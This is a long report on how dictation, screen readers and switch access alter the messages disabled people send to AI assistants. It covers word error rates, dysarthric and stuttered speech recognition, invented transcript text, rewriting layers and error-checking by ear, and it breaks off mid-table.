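# How AI assistants should interpret input from dictation, screen readers and switch access

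## What the assistant receives and what it cannot see

Many disabled people use a computer through assistive technology such as a screen reader, dictation software or a switch. When they write to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that technology affects the text the assistant receives. Dictation software transcribes some words incorrectly. A screen reader, which reads the contents of a screen aloud, can make a misspelled word sound correct to the person who wrote it. Someone who selects letters one at a time with a switch has good reason to leave out inessential words. The assistant therefore has to interpret text that may differ from what the writer meant, usually with no information about how it was written.

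An assistant here is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to text. It answers requests in conversation or carries out tasks for a user, such as changing a calendar entry or sending an email.

Suppose four people each want to move a physiotherapy appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and tell the clinic that they cannot come in the morning. The four messages below are invented examples.

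| How the person writes | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Keyboard | Please move my physio appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, and tell them I can't do mornings. |
| Dictation | please move my physio appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and tell them I can do mornings |
| Keyboard, with a screen reader to check the text by ear | Please move my physio apointment from Tuesday to Thursday, and tell them I cant do mornings. |
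| Single switch | physio tue to thu not am |

The dictated message is fluent, but its last few words mean the opposite of what the speaker said. The blind writer checked their message, but it still looks careless because a synthetic voice may well pronounce "apointment" just like "appointment". The switch user's message probably took the most work of the four, though it looks as if it took the least. It is also ambiguous, since "tue to thu" could mean a move from Tuesday to Thursday or a range of three days.

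### The technologies

*Input*, part of a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, describes speech recognition as software that recognises the human voice, which people use to dictate text or give a computer commands. Dictation means speaking a message that the software turns into text before the person sends it. Some newer dictation tools also have a rewriting layer, a second language model that tidies or shortens what the person said.

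Recognition is harder when the speaker has dysarthria, which is speech made less clear by poor control of the speech muscles. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and stroke, and it affects an estimated 170 in every 100,000 people, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026). Some people with dysarthria also have limited use of their hands, so voice control may be their best or only way to operate a computer.

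A screen reader speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display, a device that forms braille characters with small moving pins. Its user often types on an ordinary keyboard, so the screen reader doesn't alter the typed text, but it does affect which mistakes the writer can notice.

Switch access means operating a computer with one or a few buttons or similar triggers, such as a single key or a tube that responds to sipping and puffing. Typically, the software highlights items in turn, such as the rows of a letter grid and then the letters in the chosen row, and the person activates the switch when the right one is highlighted. Many switch users combine these grids with predictive text, according to the University of Sheffield's *How switches are used as an assistive technology for web users*. Some of the same people use eye tracking, which steers the pointer by following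 their eye movements.

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the tools and methods used by people who cannot rely on speech. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) reference page *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)* lists manual signs, picture boards and speech-generating devices among them. AAC and switch access overlap but are not the same. An AAC user may select words by touch, eye gaze, head pointing or scanning with a switch, and many switch users can speak.

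Most people who use assistive technology use more than one product, according to WHO's *Assistive technology* (2024). For example, a blind person may dictate a message and then check it by listening to it. If the dictation software picks a wrong word that sounds like the intended one, the person may not notice the error.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They line up the transcript with the words the person actually spoke, count the words that the recogniser wrongly substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

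WER = (S + D + I) / N

The dictated message above has one substitution, "can" for "can't", in 16 spoken words, so its word error rate is 1/16, or about 6%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser may insert words that nobody said.

Alsayegh and Masood put the word error rate of current systems below 5% on typical speech. They also tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight speakers with dysarthria. The leading services had error rates of 1 to 2% for speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for those with severe dysarthria. We can therefore infer little from a diagnosis alone about how many errors a particular person's messages will contain.

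Word error rate counts wrong words without regard to meaning. If the recogniser had dropped "please" and kept "can't", the rate would still have been 6%, but the clinic would have got the right message. Alsayegh and Masood similarly note that transcribing "medicine" as "medication" counts as much as transcribing "celebration" as "medication". The rate therefore shows reasonably well how much of a transcript is wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether an assistant could still work out the request.

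### What gets lost before the message arrives

The input channel is everything between what a person intends to say and the text the assistant receives. A lot of useful information in that channel never reaches the assistant.

Speech recognition in a web browser is the clearest case. The *Web Speech API*, a specification for adding speech input to web pages, allows a recogniser to return several transcripts of the same speech. Each has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. The browser must list the transcripts from most to least confident. For the physiotherapy message, with invented scores, the list might contain "I can do mornings" at 0.51 and "I can't do mornings" at 0.47. Anyone who saw both would want to check which was right before telling the clinic.

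By default, the speech recogniser returns only one transcript, so a web page never receives the runner-up unless its developer requests more alternatives. Even a page that receives several may put only the top one in the message box. The assistant then receives a clean sentence, with no sign that a transcript with the opposite meaning scored almost as high.

Forwarding the confidence score along with the text would help somewhat, but I would not expect it to fix the problem completely. The specification records a discussion of whether confidence can mean the same thing across different recognition engines. If it cannot, an assistant would need to know which recogniser produced a score of 0.51 before it could do much with the number.

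Some assistants take in audio directly instead of using a separate transcript, but this does not solve the problem of misrecognised speech for people with severe dysarthria, who most need it solved. Alsayegh and Masood tested audio-capable language models under default settings and found them no more accurate than conventional recognisers on severely dysarthric speech.

Screen readers and switches leave even less of a trace, because their users' text arrives as ordinary characters. Groves points out in *Should we detect screen readers is the wrong question* that the standard information a browser sends to a website does not mention a screen reader. Léonie Watson, a screen reader user quoted by McCathie Nevile (2018) on a web standards mailing list, says that apps built for a phone's own operating system can detect assistive technology, but websites and web apps cannot. Watson also calls the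 idea of detecting it extremely controversial, partly because of privacy. Even if an assistant knew that a screen reader was running, it still would not know whether an odd spelling was a mistake or someone's surname.

The user therefore has to explain what the assistant cannot see. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. One participant said that, unlike people, the assistant "doesn't ask questions about it. You just have to tell it." Explaining is most burdensome for people who type slowly. Several participants welcomed memory features, which carry facts from one conversation to the next, because they had to explain only once.

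Most of the instructions these participants described, though, concern the answer they want back rather than the text they send. The interviewer, who is also disabled, described an exception. An assistant had stored a fact about her typing speed that could have helped it interpret her messages, but inserted it into unrelated emails.

Without an explanation, an error can look identical to what the user meant to write. Dictation may turn "I can't do mornings" into "I can do mornings", a sentence many people would write and mean. However skilled the assistant is with language, it cannot recover the missing "can't" from those words alone. It needs an earlier message, a calendar, or an answer from the user.

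### Three kinds of misreading

An assistant can misread a message and try to do something the writer did not want. For example, it might look for a nine o'clock slot for the person who dictated, or read "tue to thu" as a range and try to book three days of physiotherapy.

Even when the assistant moves the appointment to the right day, it can separately fail by drawing a false conclusion about the writer's mood, competence or seriousness. It might take "physio tue to thu not am" for irritation and apologise, or take "apointment" for weak English and reply in simplified sentences. Assistants do draw conclusions about people from very little text. One participant told Taheri and colleagues that an assistant had wrongly guessed their gender from a name.

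A wrong action is anything the assistant does that the person did not want, such as telling the clinic that mornings are fine. Misread requests often lead to wrong actions, but either can occur without the other. If the assistant misses the lost "can't" but shows the user a draft, the user has a chance to catch the error. The assistant might also suspect that the word is wrong and write to the clinic anyway, which would be a wrong action even though it had not misread the request.

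Interpreting a person's message is a separate problem from writing a reply they can comfortably read. In the interviews, a blind participant tells assistants to avoid extraneous punctuation such as asterisks, and another participant asks for computer commands in boxes that are easy to copy. An assistant could follow both instructions and still answer the wrong request. It could also understand a request perfectly but fill the answer with symbols that a screen reader speaks one by one.

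### How many people this affects, and how good the evidence is

The best recent figure for AI use among screen reader users comes from WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), which drew 1,780 valid responses in July and August 2026. Only 8.2% of respondents selected none of the listed uses of AI. The sample was not controlled, and most respondents rated themselves advanced users, so the true share who use AI could be lower. The question also covered much more than conversation with an assistant. The most common use, at 60.1%, was generating image descriptions, while 40.6% used AI for guidance on an online task, which is closer to the situation this report covers.

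More than 2 million people in the United States use AAC devices, according to ASHA's *Back-to-School* (2026), but it is unclear how many of them write to assistants. WHO's figure of more than 2.5 billion people worldwide who need an assistive product is too broad to be useful here because it includes people who need glasses, hearing aids or wheelchairs.

Dictation is harder to count because many people without disabilities also dictate. In *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users for the American Foundation for the Blind. Disabled participants, especially those who were blind or had low vision, tended to use voice-activated AI for a wider range of tasks, including dictating text messages. Because everyone surveyed already used AI, the results can't show what share of disabled people use it.

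Most of the evidence about how assistants handle these messages is indirect. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) measured how language models handle transcripts and typing errors, but they used software to introduce the errors into standard test questions. Their results can show which kinds of errors a model tolerates, but not how often those errors occur in messages from switch users or dysarthric speakers. Alsayegh and Masood used recordings of real dysarthric speakers but evaluated only the transcripts, so their figures don't show how an assistant would interpret them.

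Studies that involve both disabled people and assistants are small or address other questions. Taheri and colleagues relied on what 12 people experienced with technology remembered. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, drew on the same American Foundation for the Blind survey, which had just 27 AAC users among its 1,735 participants. For those users, the survey covered the quality of their device's voice and how to improve it, but did not test how well an assistant interpreted the text they wrote.

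## How dictation changes a message

A dictated message passes through several steps before an assistant receives it. Software detects where speech starts and ends, a speech recogniser turns the sound into words, and many tools add punctuation. Some tools then rewrite the text to tidy it. The person then sends the text, or the software sends it for them.

Most of these steps can damage a message in their own way. Suppose someone wants to say, "Please move my physio appointment with Siobhan to Thursday, and tell her I can't do mornings." The invented results below each show what one step might do on its own.

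| Step | What the assistant might receive | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech | Please move my physio appointment with Siobhan to | The software stopped listening during a pause |
| Recognising words | Please move my physio appointment with Chevron to Thursday, and tell her I can do mornings. | The name is wrong and the negation is gone |
| Adding punctuation | Please move my physio appointment with Siobhan to Thursday and tell her I can't. Do mornings. | A misplaced full stop reverses the request |
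| Carrying out spoken commands | Please move my physio appointment with Siobhan to Tuesday scratch that Thursday, and tell her I can't do mornings. | The speaker corrected a slip, but the software typed the command |
| Rewriting | Move my physio appointment to Thursday. | The shorter version leaves out the therapist and the time limit |

### Detecting where speech starts and ends

In most dictation tools, the user presses a button to start and again to stop. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa usually start listening after a wake word and use an endpointer, a model that estimates whether the speaker has finished, to decide when to stop. According to *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), Apple's endpointer bases its estimate on cues such as how long the person has been silent and whether the latest word is a likely last word. The system stops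 listening once the estimate passes a set threshold. A higher threshold cuts off fewer people, but everyone waits longer for a response.

This trade-off is particularly bad for people who stutter, who may have blocks (pauses or breaks mid-speech). Apple had set its threshold to cut off about 3% of utterances from the general population. When Lea and colleagues ran it on recordings of 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8% of their utterances on average, and more than half for seven of them.

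They then raised the threshold using recordings of other people who stutter. A threshold tuned on people with a mild stutter reduced the cut-off rate to 4.9%, but increased the median wait after the end of speech from 0.45 to 1.67 seconds. One tuned on people with a severe stutter cut off 0.8% of utterances, with a median wait of 3.1 seconds. A three-second wait seems worthwhile if it lets someone finish a sentence, though I expect many people who don't stutter would dislike it as a default.

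Being cut off is less of a problem in dictation than with voice assistants because the user often controls when dictation ends. In the same researchers' survey of people who stutter, 61% of those familiar with voice assistants said that being cut off kept them from using one more often. Only 6 of 45 dictation users mentioned it when asked an open question about errors. All 27 respondents who had used a device with a hold-to-speak button found the button useful. It is less help to people whose reason for dictating is that they cannot easily hold a button.

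These results come from recordings made in 2020 and 2021 and a survey from 2022, but the problem has not gone away. *Cripping AI* (2026) still describes speech systems as often cutting off or misunderstanding people who stutter, though this is a general account and not a new measurement of how often it happens.

When dictation cuts a message off early, the result is most dangerous for an assistant if the remaining words form a complete sentence. "Move my appointment to" is obviously unfinished, but "Cancel my appointment" looks complete even if the speaker was about to add "unless the bus is running".

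### Text invented during silence

If the software keeps listening through a pause, the recogniser can make the opposite mistake and write words that nobody said. The best-known case is Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech recogniser. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which includes speech from people with aphasia, a language impairment often caused by stroke. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were absent from the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they made up associations or described violence. Speakers with longer pauses got more invented text.

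Zolkepli attributes the problem to the part of Whisper that writes the transcript, which is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, the model relies mainly on its predictions of likely text and produces a fluent sentence, such as "thank you for watching".

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce this:

- *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% less invented text on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on real speech.
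- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it ran. This lowered the rate for the large version from 86.88% to 27.33% of non-speech clips.
- Zolkepli retrained the model on audio without speech, together with clips in which a synthetic voice really does say the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. On 42 clips of room noise, the share with invented words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%.

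But the fixes don't automatically reach users. Zolkepli notes that people still download the unmodified large version about 4.6 million times a month. Newer recognisers built on language models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that three of them wrote text for 25 to 29% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for a model trained to recognise when the signal was uncertain.

Training a recogniser not to transcribe noise can also make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper produced text for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's room-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. It also produced no text for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. The repetitions were artificial, not recordings of stuttering, but the result is a good reason to test any such fix with people who stutter before releasing it.

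Most of the recent tests used audio with no speech in it. They show that recognisers can output words nobody said, but not how often this happens when a disabled person pauses halfway through a request.

### Recognising the words

Lea and colleagues describe a typical recogniser as having an acoustic part, which matches the sound to small units of speech, and a language part, which estimates which sequences of words are likely. A decoder combines the two to produce candidate transcripts. This design explains why recognition errors are usually real words in a plausible order, which makes them hard to spot in text.

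Dictation often gets names wrong because many of them are rare and sound like something more common. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Qwen-Audio ASR Team, 2026) found that Alibaba's recogniser correctly transcribed only 62% of the person names in a set of uncommon terms, compared with 32% and 37% for two competing systems. When the researchers gave Alibaba's system a list of likely names, its accuracy rose to 99%. Some tools let users build such a list themselves. Microsoft (2025), for example, says its dictation can use a custom vocabulary in Voice Access, the Windows tool for controlling a computer by voice.

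Earlier text can help in the same way. The Qwen-Audio recogniser transcribed "our TCC will be" as "our GGC will be" when given the phrase alone, but transcribed it correctly when also given the preceding transcript, which mentioned TCC repeatedly. A dictation tool that receives each message separately doesn't have that context.

Stuttering causes different errors, because the recogniser turns repeated syllables into extra words. In an example from Lea and colleagues, someone repeats the start of "add" while saying "Add apples to my grocery list", and the recogniser produces "had had balls to my grocery list". Among the 41 participants with a moderate or severe stutter, 80.9% of errors were inserted words and 1.6% were missing ones. Their word error rate averaged 25.4%. The researchers reduced it to 9.9% by making the recogniser favour likely phrases, penalising extra words and removing repetitions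 afterwards.

The same study checked whether the voice assistant would have identified the right command. For the 22 participants with a severe stutter, the word error rate was 49.2%, but the assistant misidentified the command only 18.4% of the time. Short commands such as setting a timer are relatively easy to recognise from a few correct words. I would be wary of expecting a long request to a language model to tolerate errors as well, because a name or date may appear in it only once.

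Dictation can drop negations. "Can" and "can't" differ by only a small sound and both fit most sentences, so neither the audio nor the surrounding words help the recogniser much in choosing between them.

### Dysarthric speech: the TORGO benchmark

Alsayegh and Masood's tests of eight commercial services give the most detailed picture of how dictation changes dysarthric speech when the service hasn't been trained on the speaker. They used recordings of eight speakers, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS, from the public TORGO collection. They kept only utterances of three or more words, 732 in all, so the results don't cover one-word messages such as "yes" or "stop".

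| Severity | Speakers | Word error rate, best to worst service | Transcripts with no errors | Transcripts with an error rate of 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% to 7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% to 31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% to 68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The last two columns combine all eight services. For severe dysarthria, the results for individual utterances clustered at both extremes. About one transcript in ten was perfect, while more than a quarter had at least as many errors as there were spoken words. An average error rate of 60% is therefore misleading, because it suggests a message with a bit less than half its words intact.

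Speakers within the same category also differed a lot. Averaged across services, the error rate was 49.3% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 77.5% for another. The speakers in TORGO did not all read the same sentences, which may explain some of that gap.

Some of the worst errors were fluent sentences. When one speaker said "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts audio, returned "The soldiers have lost." An assistant that received only this text would have no sign that it was wrong. Other errors were obvious. GPT-4o produced text in another language for 38 of the 284 severe utterances, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once returned about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

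Alsayegh and Masood also looked for transcripts that had many wrong words but kept the meaning. They used BERTScore, which automatically compares the meaning of two texts. Of 1,857 transcripts with an error rate of at least 50%, only 23, or 1.2%, scored 70 or more. That suggests badly damaged transcripts seldom keep their meaning, but the threshold may be too strict. "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls" became "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls", which most readers would understand, yet it scored only 57.6. The measure also doesn't account for anything an assistant might know from the conversation.

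Some of the audio models made fewer errors when told to produce a word-for-word English transcript. For severe dysarthria, the three instructions tested lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to about 55%. The shortest instruction worked nearly as well as the longest. The instructions seem to have helped mostly by keeping the models from switching to other languages.

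The Gemini models, which rarely had that problem, did not consistently improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on moderate dysarthria, from 22.5% to 27.1% with the longest instruction. An instruction that helps one model may therefore not help another. Alsayegh and Masood ran all the tests in September 2025, and companies have since released newer models, so the rankings are probably out of date.

### The Speech Accessibility Project Challenge

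Training recognisers on dysarthric speech is the main reason for optimism about how well they can handle it. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, records people with disabilities that affect their speech and shares the recordings with researchers. For its 2025 competition, it provided about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

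Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries. The organisers tested the entries on speakers who were not in the training recordings, and excluded sentences that also appeared in those recordings. Twelve teams had a lower word error rate than Whisper without further training, which scored 17.82%. The best team scored 8.11% and also came first on SemScore, which measures how well meaning is preserved.

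The winners started with Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser that already performed well on ordinary speech, and trained it further on the project's recordings. In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) explain that they expected a strong general recogniser to be a better starting point than the models researchers usually chose for dysarthric speech, and the result supports that expectation.

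It would be a mistake to conclude that error rates on dysarthric speech have fallen from over 51% to 8%. The two studies differ in several ways:

- **Speakers.** People with Parkinson's disease recorded about three quarters of the challenge's test audio, whereas TORGO's speakers had cerebral palsy or ALS. The 51% figure also covers only the four TORGO speakers with severe dysarthria, while 8.11% is an average over a much more varied group.
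- **Training.** The leading challenge entries had trained on hundreds of hours of similar speech. Alsayegh and Masood used commercial services as they came.
- **Scoring.** Zheng and colleagues compared each transcript with two correct versions, one with fillers and false starts and one without, and counted whichever gave the lower error rate. They also gave longer utterances more weight, while Alsayegh and Masood weighted every utterance equally.

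Both studies tested Whisper large-v3 without extra training, so its results can be used to compare the two sets of recordings. Its error rate was 22.81% on the challenge's final test and about 27% on TORGO, averaged over all 732 utterances. The recordings may therefore be closer in overall difficulty than 8% and 51% suggest, although even this comparison is approximate because the scoring rules differ.

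Even with an average error rate of 8%, recognition is also poor for some people. For speakers with Parkinson's disease, the best entry's error rate averaged 9.61%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between speakers. These were competition entries, so someone using the dictation button on a phone may not get the same accuracy.

### Punctuation and spoken commands

Speech contains no commas or full stops, so the software has to add them or leave one long run of words. Wrong punctuation in a request can matter as much as a wrong word. "No mornings, please" and "No, mornings, please" have opposite meanings, though the words are the same. The TORGO and challenge scores don't show such errors because both sets of researchers removed nearly all punctuation before counting.

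People who operate a computer entirely by voice also have to switch between dictating words and giving commands such as "delete that". *VoiceAlign* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2026) analysed four systems that support both: Apple's Voice Control, Dragon, and the separate Voice Access tools from Microsoft and Google. If a person pauses mid-command for more than about one or two seconds, the system discards the unfinished command and often treats the rest as new input. Someone who says "replace Tuesday", pauses, and then says "with Thursday" could end up with the words "with Thursday" in their message.

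The researchers also watched 16 people correct text with Apple's Voice Control. The participants had no speech difficulties but still struggled with the exact wording the commands required. For example, the system accepted "delete" followed by a phrase but not "remove". Some thought aloud, and the software typed their expressions of frustration into the document. Participants often could not tell which mode was active or whether the system had recognised a command.

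*VoiceAlign* is a possible solution. It uses a language model to convert loosely worded commands into the form that existing software accepts, and it waits longer when the speaker pauses. In a test with 12 people, it halved the number of failed commands. Until such tools are common, an assistant should expect the occasional "scratch that" or muttered complaint in the middle of a request.

### How a rewriting layer works

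A rewriting layer tries to turn speech into the text the person would have typed. If someone says "um, move it to Tuesday, no, Thursday", the layer might produce "Move it to Thursday." This helps many people who stutter. One of Lea and colleagues' respondents complained that dictation wrote down every filler word, so the message made no sense and they had to type it instead.

In the older design, the recogniser produces a transcript and a separate language model edits it. The editing model receives only the transcript, so if the recogniser has already turned "can't" into "can", the editor will usually improve the wording but leave the wrong meaning. It may also change words that were right, a problem that *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) examines. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), researchers asked a language model to return only corrected transcripts.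 Its failures included an expanded version of the text, a blank reply and a sentence that ended in "two" repeated nine times.

The Qwen-Audio recogniser transcribes and cleans up speech in one model that has access to the audio. Depending on the instruction it is given, it writes either exactly what the person said or a polished version. To train it, the Qwen-Audio ASR Team had a language model clean up transcripts of real recordings and discarded examples that lost meaning or gained unsupported content. They also had a language model add fillers, repetitions and self-corrections to clean text, which a synthetic voice then read out. The recogniser learned to produce the clean version from the messy speech.

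On the team's own five-point scale, polishing raised readability from 2.53 to 3.44. The combined model scored 3.44 for faithfulness to the speaker, almost the same as the older two-step design's 3.47. The combined model is faster, but these scores are not evidence that it preserves meaning better.

Some tools that disabled people rely on now rewrite dictated text. In Microsoft's Voice Access, a feature called fluid dictation uses a small language model on the user's computer to correct grammar and punctuation and remove filler words. According to Microsoft's *History of voice access updates*, it is on by default on supported computers, though users can turn it off with a spoken command. Google's *Here's how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026) describes a similar feature that removes fillers and applies corrections people make mid-sentence.

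Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, goes further with a feature called Rambler, which also shortens long, run-on speech. 9to5Google (2026) found that it shows no text until the person has finished speaking and tapped a button. Users can still choose the older form of dictation. Brunelle, in *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, complains that the feature can change the intent of what he dictates and that he has no way to catch it. This is only one user's experience, but the weakness is real, because a person who never sees the original transcript has to check the polished text against their memory of what they said.

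Rewriting also removes evidence that the assistant could have used. An assistant that receives "Tuesday, no, Thursday" can see the correction and could check which day the person meant. If the rewriting layer keeps only the wrong day, the assistant can't tell that the person mentioned another. I think it would be best to send the assistant both the original transcript and the rewritten version, at least for requests that lead to an action.

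### Sending the message

How easily a user can catch a dictation error before sending depends on the tool. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* explains that Claude's desktop app puts dictated words in the message box, where the user can edit them before sending. On a phone, the user holds the microphone button while speaking and releases it to send the message. Claude's separate voice mode, for spoken conversation, lets the user choose between hands-free listening and holding a button while talking.

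Editing dictated text can be hard work, even when a tool allows it. About half of the dictation users in Lea and colleagues' survey said they always or often revised or restated what they had dictated. Correcting text by voice is harder still. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah found that participants could not select a misspelled word by saying it, because the software could not recognise the misspelling. Participants usually selected a neighbouring word instead and moved across from there, which mostly took three commands. Someone who can correct text only by voice may reasonably leave in a mistake they have noticed and hope the assistant works out what they meant.

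## How screen readers shape what people write and check

A screen reader affects a message mainly by making some mistakes hard to notice. Suppose someone dictates "I lost my sight" and the software writes "I lost my site". A sighted person may spot the wrong word on the screen, but a blind person who plays the message back won't hear the mistake, because the two words sound the same.

Screen readers can also affect what people copy into a message and how they refer to things on the screen. There is much less evidence for these effects, and some are only plausible guesses.

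### Checking a message by ear

The "lost my site" error really happened. In *Exploring the use of speech input by blind people on mobile devices*, Azenkot and Lee (2013) watched eight blind people write paragraphs on an iPod with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. Most participants listened to their text word by word and checked a word letter by letter if it sounded wrong. This method misses "site" because it sounds the same as "sight", so the listener has no reason to check the spelling.

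Another participant said "you can hike" and the recogniser wrote "you can't hike". The participant didn't notice, even though the two phrases sound slightly different. A blind person who dictated the physiotherapy message could easily miss the loss of "can't" in the same way.

VoiceOver's speech also left out details that a sighted person would see. It read capital and lowercase letters the same way and conveyed punctuation only through pauses and intonation. None of the participants used the setting that made it speak punctuation marks aloud. The iPod sometimes underlined words it had recognised with low confidence and offered alternatives when they were touched, but VoiceOver did not announce this. Apple may have fixed some of these problems since 2013, but "site" and "sight" will still sound the same whenever a screen reader speaks them as whole words.

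People put up with this because typing on a touchscreen with a screen reader is much slower. Participants averaged 19.5 words a minute when dictating and 4.3 on the on-screen keyboard. The dictation figure includes reviewing and editing, which took up 80.3% of the time. Azenkot and Lee also surveyed 169 people, 64 of whom were blind or had low vision. Of those 64, 91% had recently dictated on a phone, compared with 55% of the sighted respondents.

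Editing reduced the average word error rate of the dictated paragraphs from 10.2% to 3.2%, about the same as for typed ones. But the researchers could not know exactly what each person had meant to write, so in the finished text they counted only misspellings, words that made no sense in context and clear grammatical mistakes. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning could pass as correct, so the 3.2% may leave out the errors most likely to mislead an assistant.

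Typed messages tend to contain misspellings, such as "apointment", rather than the real but wrong words that dictation produces. Some participants had turned off automatic correction because they found its suggestions hard to monitor and dismiss, and VoiceOver did not announce when the iPod underlined a misspelling, so these errors are more likely to stay in. They are usually harmless to an assistant because, unlike with dictation errors, the intended word is obvious.

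### How many errors people catch

Hong and Findlater (2018), in *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio-Only Interaction*, measured how well sighted people find speech recognition errors by listening. Twenty-four people each dictated 60 short phrases and listened to a synthetic voice read out the transcripts. They found only 44% of the errors, even though they could see the correct phrase while they listened. About a fifth of the errors they reported were not errors. Hong (2021) describes the experiment in detail in *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition*.

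Half of the participants were native English speakers, and Hong sorted the 183 errors that this group missed:

| Type of error | Share of missed errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several words involved | 58.5% | "storm redoubles" became "stormy doubles" |
| One word replaced by another | 31.1% | "inquire" became "acquire" |
| Punctuation within a word | 3.8% | "state's" became "states" |
| Other or unclear | 6.6% | |

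Listeners were better at judging whether a phrase contained any error. Native speakers in a quiet room got this right 90% of the time, but the recogniser made few mistakes with native speakers, so many of the phrases were correct and a listener could score well just by accepting them.

Online experiments then tested ways to make errors easier to hear. With a 150-millisecond pause between words, participants missed 33% fewer multi-word errors, probably because the pause separates words that would otherwise run together. Speeding the voice up to 300 words a minute made participants worse at detecting errors. Playing the transcript twice made no difference, which suggests that telling people to listen more carefully won't help much.

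Blind people may be no better than sighted people at catching dictation errors by ear, even though many of them listen to synthetic speech all day. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (2020), Hong, Vaing and colleagues asked 12 blind and 12 sighted people to dictate messages and identify the errors by ear, with the screen blank for everyone. The researchers expected the blind participants to do better, but they found only 40% of the errors, which was not significantly different from the sighted participants' result. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for blind listeners, but it still shows that experience with a screen reader is far from enough to solve the problem.

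The recogniser's confidence score might help if people could hear it. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had 48 sighted people dictate sentences, listen to each transcript once and say whether it was right. They compared four ways of playing the transcript:

| Playback | Correct answers | Time to listen and answer |
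|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when the recogniser was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Normal speed, with a warning beep when the recogniser was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing down only the doubtful transcripts raised detection by a relative 12% compared with slowing down all of them. The gain over normal speed, from 80% to 85%, was not statistically significant. The idea is promising because it adds little listening time, but it needs testing with blind people, who may already use their screen readers at much faster speeds.

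Users who know that a transcript contains an error still have to find it. Across all four versions, participants located 49% of the errors. They found 62% of missing words but only 2% of inserted ones. This is a problem for blind people who stutter, because inserted words make up most of the errors in transcripts of stuttered speech.

People don't seem to realise how many errors they miss. In Nowrin and Vertanen's experiment, 94% of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. Gaines and Vertanen (2025) interviewed 12 blind adults for *Perceptions of Blind Adults on Non-Visual Mobile Text Entry*, and most said that errors were fairly easy to detect when the phone read their text back. Both groups could judge only by the errors they had noticed, so an assistant should not treat "I checked it" as strong evidence that a dictated message is right.

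### Correcting the errors they notice

Gaines and Vertanen's participants complained much more about fixing errors than about finding them. When a screen reader speaks a word, the user may not know whether the cursor is at the beginning or the end of it. A few participants did not know how to move back to an error. They deleted the text and started again, or sent the message with the error and followed it with a correction.

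An assistant that receives "sight not site" right after another message should treat it as a correction to that message, not a new request. This works much better if the assistant hasn't yet acted on the uncorrected message.

Seven of the 12 participants mainly used dictation to write on their phones, and three more used it as a second method. All ten complained about its accuracy. One also said that the phone tried to send the message when they paused to think. A correction may therefore arrive mid-thought, or the second half of a request may arrive as a separate message.

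### Traces that a screen reader might leave in the text

Some unusual features of a message could come from how a blind person reads or types. The examples in this table are invented, and the evidence behind them varies a lot.

| Possible trace | What the assistant might receive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken labels in pasted text | Heading level 2 Opening hours link Book online | Plausible only |
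| Screen reader speech in a dictated message | Move my appointment to send button Thursday | Plausible only |
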